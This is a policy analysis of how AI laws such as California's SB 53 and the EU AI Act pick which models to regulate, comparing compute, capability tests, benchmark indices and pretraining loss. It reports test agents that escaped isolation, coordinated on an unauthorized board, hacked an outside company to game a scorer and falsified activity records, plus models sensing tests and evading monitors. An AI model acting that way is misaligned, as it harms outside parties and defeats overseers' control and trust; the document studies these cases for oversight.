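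OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files and organized joint projects with hundreds of participants. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

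An unnoticed flaw in the benchmark gave many of the agents exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on August 10, gives the earlier explanation, that they wanted the answers. The attack was unnecessary, because the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers.

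The agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Trying to pass a test was enough to lead them to do so, without any need for a hostile aim. A regulator who knew every agent's declared purpose would therefore have had no warning.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes, and a later compromise of its infrastructure. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. To analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. The attack itself is not in doubt, because both OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it.

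Other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic reviewed its own tests afterwards and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after a mistake in the test setup let them reach the internet. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

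### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Either of two thresholds in the law could have ruled out a report. The compute threshold determines whether a model is a frontier model, and the definition of a critical safety incident determines whether an event is serious enough. A developer has to report only if both thresholds are met.

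McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, says that California's own review blames reliance on the compute threshold. But most of the incident definition would have excluded the attack however much compute the models had used:

| Kind of critical safety incident | What else the law requires | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
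| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

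The attack is most naturally described as a loss of control, and the only reason it does not meet that part of the definition is that nobody was hurt.

Only the deception clause might have covered it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents extensively researched how to falsify their own activity records, and that about 7% of the transcripts they checked contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to mislead the scorer, which was part of OpenAI's testing system, so one could argue that they were deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. It is harder to say whether this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Snow also spoke 16 days before the investigators published these findings.

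The law excludes safety evaluations only in its deception clause, and only if they are designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad.

It is unclear whether the compute condition was also unmet, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of threat, but she may have meant compute, since a company can meet or miss a compute threshold.

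The attack therefore did not meet the harm requirements, and it may not have met the compute requirement either. McCandlish may be right about the compute threshold, but even with a lower threshold, the attack would have been reportable only under the deception clause. The Governor of California announced recommendations from the state's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that address both problems through wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies.

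Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to trigger coverage. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as the other bill and also had a cost condition, so Wiener's claim depends partly on the same unpublished figures.

A reporting duty would have changed little in this case, because OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21, eight days after it ended. The duty matters more when a company doesn't disclose an incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, according to Mission Local.

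The Office of Emergency Services says legislators did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, but a law meant to warn the state about new dangers gives little warning if it mostly requires reports after people have been injured. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has also asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

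### Europe's exemption for research

Whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests is also open to dispute. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The case for the exemption is straightforward for OpenAI's unreleased model, which the company was testing and had not put on the market. It is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

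The exception for real-world testing may not help a regulator, even though the agents attacked a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face. On this reading, a company oddly keeps the exemption if its containment fails by accident, but would lose it if it deliberately ran a careful trial outside the laboratory.

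Article 55 gives a regulator a better argument, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from release and use. If the Act exempted everything before release, the word "development" would add little. A company could reply that the duty begins at release and then covers how it developed the model. The Act's preamble supports both sides. It provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also excludes models used only for research before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

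The exemption therefore probably doesn't protect tests of a model already on the market, but it gives a company a serious defense for tests of an unreleased one. The exemption also classifies by purpose, since legislators treated research before release more lightly than commercial use. The July attack shows that research can harm an outside company just as directly.

### Internal deployment

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers, for example to write code or run experiments. This work has a declared use, but neither Colorado nor the EU lists software development as high-risk. The danger depends less on the use than on whether the model can access the company's source code, its training computers or the parameters of its other models.

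SB 53 does cover this stage. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

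These rules leave the company a lot of discretion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The statute doesn't define "extensively", or specify whether a test like OpenAI's counts as internal use. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't compare them with what later went wrong.

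A company also doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps in-house. California defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and doesn't count access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for a year and publish nothing specific about it.

The revenue condition leaves another gap, because the duties on internal use apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing needs neither a framework nor quarterly summaries, even though its models are used only internally. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but most kinds only after someone had died or been injured.

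### Theft of the model

Someone who steals a model doesn't declare a use to anyone, and copying a model is far easier than training one. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 is a 671-gigabyte file, which would take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Training it took 2.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek published V3, but a closed model is also a file that someone can copy.

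Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's monitoring or account checks, and can fine-tune it to remove its built-in refusals. The developer can't switch off the stolen copy. A use-based law helps little, since the developer did not choose the use and the thief will ignore requirements such as impact assessments.

A compute threshold is more useful than deployment context for preventing model theft because it can identify models worth protecting before anyone steals them. SB 53 uses a threshold this way by requiring large frontier developers to describe how they secure unreleased model parameters.

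SB 53's incident rules are much weaker. The theft of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a company's best model, the company would not have to tell the state until someone had been hurt as a result, and even then it might not know that the injury was connected to its model.

### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's parameters usually explains what the model is for, as SB 53 requires for frontier models. But people who run the model on their own computers can use it for other purposes, and the developer usually won't know.

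Classifying AI systems by use still works for many ordinary harms. An employer's résumé screener is the same regulated use whether the employer builds it from a downloaded model or rents a closed one, and a rejected applicant can complain in either case. But someone using a model to make a weapon has strong reasons to keep that use secret, and there is no equivalent of the applicant to be notified or to complain.

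The decision to publish is also hard to reverse. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The original tests may miss an ability that someone discovers a year later. A regulator who waits to see how people use an open model will therefore have few options left if one of those uses is catastrophic.

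SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information doesn't cover information that only other foundation models provide. This mostly prevents a developer from arguing that its release adds no danger because a rival has already published a model that gives the same help. It also means that a release can count as a catastrophic risk even when it adds little to what people could already do.

### Misuse of a lawful product

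People who want to misuse AI can open an account with a general-purpose chatbot instead of stealing or downloading a model. The developer may describe its product honestly while the user hides a harmful purpose or states no purpose.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one in a million wants help with a weapon that could kill many people. If the company asked all users to declare their purpose, those 100 people would lie. The declarations wouldn't help the company find them, though a false one might help a prosecutor later.

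The company could instead monitor what people ask. Suppose this flags 95% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. Reporting everyone flagged to the police would be absurd. Refusing to answer a few detailed questions about a pathogen would be much easier to defend, although five dangerous users would still go undetected.

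Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing emails applies only partly here. Some requests about weapons have so few innocent explanations that a model can refuse them without knowing the user's purpose. Many questions about microbiology are harder to judge, since a student, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could all ask them in the same words.

Under SB 53, expert-level help with a biological weapon can count as a catastrophic risk whatever the developer intended the model for, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that did $2 billion in damage would count if a frontier model carried it out unsupervised, but apparently not if a criminal supervised the model at each step. The legislature may not have intended to exclude supervised attacks, since its findings list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks and mention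 malicious use as well as malfunction.

### Two senses of context

The evidence from a model's life cycle counts heavily against context as a proxy for risk if context means only the declared purpose, the narrow sense on which lists of high-risk uses mostly depend. More broadly, context includes everything a system can reach and affect, such as its tools, its network connections, the people and laboratories that act on its answers, and the safeguards around it.

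In this broad sense, context matters. The same parameters can be fairly harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with access to a company's network. OpenAI's agents would have had less opportunity to attack Hugging Face if their safety filters had been on, or if they had been unable to reach the internet or communicate with one another.

Anthropic relied on deployment context when it finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The California State Assembly paper describes how the company withheld the model from the public and first gave access to selected companies and infrastructure organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The restriction left the model's abilities unchanged but limited access to people with a reason to repair systems. Similarly, a model that designs virus genomes is less dangerous when its user lacks an expert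 laboratory.

The number of copies is part of the broad context too. Suppose that a barrier around a test holds in 9,999 of every 10,000 runs. It would probably hold for a single agent, but with 30,000 independent runs the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 95%

These figures are invented, and OpenAI's agents were not independent. Once they could communicate, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

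The two senses of context give a regulator different information at each stage:

| Stage | Declared purpose | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Making a model | Tools, network access and monitoring |
| Testing | Measuring an ability | Isolation, safeguards and the number of agents |
| Internal deployment | Coding or research | Access to company systems and human review |
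| After theft | None | Almost nothing about the stolen copy |
| After open release | The developer's stated uses | Almost nothing about downloaded copies |
| Misuse of a hosted product | None, or a false one | Accounts, safeguards and monitoring |

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that safety is not a property of the model. This supports looking at the broad context, because the defenses they propose sit in places like an email provider's link checker. It doesn't show that a regulator can find the danger by asking what a product is for. Newsom's veto message, which stressed high-risk environments and critical decisions, relied more on this narrower sense of context.

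Even the broad sense has a serious weakness, because a capable model may be able to change its own context. OpenAI intended its agents to have no general internet access, but they obtained it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Better controls would still help, since Anthropic's three incidents began with a misconfigured test, an ordinary mistake that engineers can fix. But a barrier that contains a weak model may not contain a stronger one, so judging whether a setting is safe requires some estimate of what the model can do.

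After a model is stolen or openly released, its developer can no longer rely on safeguards and has to consider what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals and connecting it to better tools. The argument for judging a model by its abilities is strongest in these cases.

A regulator would also struggle to use the broad context to decide which companies a law covers. A company can declare a system's purpose on a form, but what an agent can reach may change whenever an engineer connects a new tool, and in July OpenAI was wrong about what its own agents could reach. An inspector could check simpler facts, such as whether a test system has a route to the internet, whether its safeguards are on, and who can copy the parameters. But the inspector would first need another way to know which companies to visit.

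## Tests, benchmark indices and pretraining loss as substitutes for compute

A regulator deciding which AI developers to inspect could look at what their models can do instead of how much compute went into them. Testers can check a model for a specific dangerous ability, or combine its scores on many ordinary tests into an index. After pretraining, a developer can also measure how well the model predicts text.

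### Tests for particular dangers

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a model a task that resembles a feared harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an especially realistic version. Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

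Companies turn such tests into triggers by naming a capability in advance and saying what they will do if a model has it. Sixteen AI companies signed such commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. California's SB 53 gives these commitments some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to describe their capability thresholds in a safety framework and follow it. The legislature used compute and revenue to define which developers must have thresholds, but let each developer set its own.

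OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for hacking. In the 2025 version, a model reaches this level if, roughly, it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". AISI says its Zero Energy result, in which both models broke into a hardened network on every completed run, supports the rating.

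The 2025 framework requires safeguards both during development and before release for a model at this level. But testers need a trained model, and later post-training can add abilities that an early version lacked. A company that waits for test results may therefore have done much of the development without the safeguards.

The cost of testing a model varies widely with the danger being tested. At AISI's median of $168 a run, twelve hacking attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, not counting the work of building the network. A trial with novices is far more expensive. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed without a model and 20% with one. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person spent ten days in a laboratory, the trial would take 4,000 person-days for one model.

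The result might also be out of date by the time it arrived. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, METR estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long an expert would take.

### How a test can understate ability

A model's test score depends partly on the testers' skill. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for agents with low and high "elicitation", meaning how much work goes into their prompts, tools and supporting software. If a law set a threshold score without specifying how much of this work to do, a developer could do very little.

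Test results also depend on how much access the testers have. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 LessWrong discussion, includes a complaint that AISI seemed to have had only shallow access to the model, so users with more time and newer techniques might later find abilities that AISI had missed. This problem can be fixed, since AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models with their cyber safeguards off.

Even with perfect prompting, a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails 12 out of 12 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts.

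A model might also perform below its ability because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic measures how often its models show this awareness, and Fable 5.2, the strongest of four recent Claude models, showed it most often. Awareness doesn't prove that a model is underperforming, but it is a reason to trust reassuring results less. Testers can fine-tune the model on the task to bring out hidden ability, if the developer gives them enough access.

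Capability tests don't help with a danger that nobody thought to test for. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers compute as the main trigger. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, considers capability evaluations vital to AI companies' commitments but doesn't think they are on track to fill that role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

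Dangerous-capability tests are the best available measure for predicting a specific harm, but they are more reliable at showing that a model needs safeguards than at showing that it doesn't.

### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests using item response theory, a method that statisticians developed for exams. It predicts a model's score on a test as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

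C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, explains that models don't need to have taken the same tests. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, they can be compared through test 2.

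The index reflects post-training, which is its main advantage over a count of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes that acceleration to OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later.

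The index would be imprecise as a legal threshold. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so it would be uncertain whether the model exceeded a threshold of 155. The best models have recently improved by 14 points a year, and at that pace the interval covers about six months of progress.

A law would also have to specify whose index it uses. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's method, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, a companion to the page on the index, says the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's, so it would exceed a threshold of 170 only on Anthropic's index.

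Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that companies would be deterred from deliberately lowering a score because they would have to make their product worse or lie about the results, and auditors could catch a lie fairly easily. This is convincing for a model on sale, because outsiders can test what customers use. It is weaker for a model that a company keeps in-house and tests itself, because the company can lower the score through weak prompting without making the model any less useful.

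### When tests become too easy

A test on which every model scores close to 100% can no longer distinguish between them. Take a test of 200 questions with a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.2 (invented figures):

| Model's ability | Expected score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 100 |
| 140 | 88% | 176 |
| 150 | 98% | 196 |
| 160 | 99.8% | 199 or 200 |

Going from 140 to 150 on the index adds 20 correct answers, but going from 150 to 160 adds only three. A few errors in the answer key could hide that three-answer difference. Harder tests solve this problem for the index, as long as people keep writing them.

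Saturation does little harm to a rule that imposes duties above a certain score, because a model that gets everything right has clearly exceeded that score. But it is a serious problem for a company that wants to show its model is safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that companies justify releases partly by using tests to put an upper limit on a model's risk. The tests can't provide that limit once the model passes them.

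The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems. Solving one would be strong evidence of ability, but a failure would be hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult these problems are.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss, which requires no tests, as a shared measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text.

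Raschka (2026) explains how pretraining loss is calculated in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 50%, the word's loss is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. If it is 25%, the word's loss is 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over the whole text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of 2.1. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely options.

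Pachocki matched the losses of OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code, to abilities that appeared at about the same time:

| Loss | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A newer model | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
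| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to change the field |

An unreleased OpenAI model from November had already reached 0.732. At the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would need two and a half to four months to go from that level to between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One milestone for moving to the next limit might be a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki names neither a first limit nor a date.

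The case for using pretraining loss is that it saturates more slowly than tests do and might give warning of abilities nobody is testing for. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers given a limit of 0.70 would know to be careful below it, but not which abilities to look for.

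Pachocki concedes several weaknesses, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the minimum loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error, but if the minimum is 0.65, it removes 55%. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very different gains in ability.

### Why the two companies' figures don't compare

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) lists the values. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an internal model from November.

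All of these are far below OpenAI's 0.732, but they don't show that Claude predicts text better. Each company measured loss on its own code, and some code is much more predictable than other code, so the same model would get different losses on the two samples.

The way a model splits text into tokens also affects its loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 200 each, a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.80, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 1.00. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

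Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. That dataset would remove the first difference, and measuring error per character would remove the second. A third difference would remain, because a model predicts text better if it has trained on similar text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used scores on ordinary tests rather than loss to compare models trained on different data.

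*Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, reports that only the slopes can be compared for now. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.031 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the internal model of November 2026. This acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's, which was sevenfold.

That difference fits gw's (2026) argument in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve mostly reflects one company catching up.

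### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's index, make this plain:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
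| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The three Claude Sonnet models with the same loss of 0.279 still rose from 130 to 140.5 on the index. The index also sped up much less in 2026 than OpenAI's loss did. To explain the gap, METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

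Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. For example, developers usually shrink their adjustments to the parameters near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change this step and get an equally good model after reinforcement learning.

In a cruder example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual tokenizer or a new training objective was also a trick.

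### A push toward reinforcement learning

The remaining objection is that a limit stopping companies from improving their base models could encourage them to compete by applying more reinforcement learning to the models they had. They could even move some ordinary text prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed task can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developer wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in one can make a model's behavior worse.

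As evidence, Kaplan gives scores from an automated audit of misaligned behavior for four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the base models get stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 may have recognized the test and behaved well for that reason. The comparison also varies the base model and not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it can't show that more reinforcement learning makes a given model worse.

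A stronger base model carries its own risk because it can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI found that its models could do more tasks this way as their loss fell. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has published an experiment comparing the two risks, so which is greater remains a matter of judgment.

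A limit on pretraining loss could give companies an incentive to improve their models through post-training instead. The step from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much capability a company can gain with almost the same loss, and Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit held. If a company then broke the limit, or developers agreed to lift it, using those methods could cause a sudden jump in capability.

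Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this arrangement. Companies might also wait some days after training a model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

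Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit based on loss, even in its simple form, if a reasonable third party administered it. They expect that developers could amend a flawed standard once one existed. That is a fair argument for a voluntary agreement between companies that want to slow down. But a loss limit would be a weak basis for a law, because a company could evade it by making its loss look worse.

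### Closer to the danger, but later and harder to get?

The measures closest to actual harm tend to arrive last, and one might expect them to be the hardest to check as well:

| Measure | Earliest useful figure | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An estimate before training | Records from the developer or its cloud company |
| Pretraining loss | A forecast before training, a result after pretraining | The base model, the test text and details of the training |
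| Capabilities index | After post-training | Access to the finished model |
| Dangerous-capability test | After post-training | Access without safeguards, a test environment and experts |

The evidence mostly supports the pattern for timing. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast loss, but they can't forecast o3's abilities from its loss, which is nearly the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch AI's index by September 2026, while AISI published its Zero Energy result in December, though AISI may have had it earlier. The order isn't fixed, because testers can try a dangerous task on a half-finished model, but a failure at that stage is weak evidence of what the final version can do.

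The pattern is much weaker for verification. Epoch AI and AISI have both published measurements of what GPT-6 Astra can do, but OpenAI has not published its training compute. McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimated Claude's compute. For a model on sale, an index can therefore be easier to check than compute, even though it measures something closer to the danger. Pretraining loss is also closer to ability than compute is, and Kaplan considers it a much better guide because algorithms have improved so fast. But outsiders can't check either company's loss curve, since both used private code.

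Tests and indices lose their advantage when a model has not been released. Anthropic's internal model from November scores 186.3 on the company's index, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, and the public knows this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A regulator would have to learn that such a model existed, and would then need a right of access to measure it. The regulator might learn of a large training run from cloud companies' records without the developer's help, but only someone with access to the model can provide its loss or index score.

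## Rules that combine several measures, and how they are updated

Every measure of AI risk misses something, so most recent laws and proposals use more than one. A legislature then has to decide which measures to combine, whether a company must meet all of them or only one to be covered, and who may change the thresholds as AI improves.

### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds by what they measure and gives an example of each from another field of law:

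| What the threshold measures | Possible AI threshold | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | American businesses with 10 or fewer employees need not keep certain logs of work injuries |
| The cost of development | Training compute or money spent | Chemical plants that emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year need a permit |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
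| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

The working group advises legislators to start from what they want to achieve. A compute threshold is only a proxy for their concerns. A legislature that wants to exempt startups can use revenue or headcount, while one that wants to prevent the misuse of a particular ability should test for that ability. If legislators worry that too much of society will depend on one model, they can count its users.

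The working group therefore recommends against using training compute alone. Compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes its model or how widely people adopt it. The working group thinks test results and downstream impact are more promising, but neither is ready. Nobody has settled which tests are reliable, and the developer of an open model often doesn't know who uses it.

### Requiring both tests, or either one

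Two tests can be combined in ways that have nearly opposite effects. Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of dangerous developers and covers 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent (all invented figures):

| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both tests required | 36% | 1% |
| Either test is enough | 4% | 19% |

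Applying a rule only to companies that meet both tests spares more harmless companies but also misses more dangerous ones. Companies with high revenue also tend to train with a lot of compute, so these effects would usually be smaller than if the two tests were unrelated.

California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it supported the exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. Anthropic called the compute threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

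The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House, would exempt small companies entirely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft closely follows the state laws but adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer; SB 53's definition has no such threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes that the draft also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting into subsidiaries.

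LawAI, a legal research group that commented on the California working group's draft, supports using compute as a first filter but wants legislators to pair it with tiered duties, exemptions and more than one definition of a covered model. It considers capability tests a particularly promising complement to compute. Tiers work well when legislators are unsure how much to require, but they don't help with a dangerous model that falls below the lowest tier.

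### Designation in Europe

The EU's AI Act deals with that problem by letting the European Commission add models one at a time. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider rebuts the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore mostly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case about a model's risk.

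Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute or its cost, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

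Ten thousand businesses is a low threshold, and plenty of ordinary software has more customers. Reaching that threshold meets only one of several criteria for classifying a model as one with systemic risk, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model as a whole belongs with the most advanced ones.

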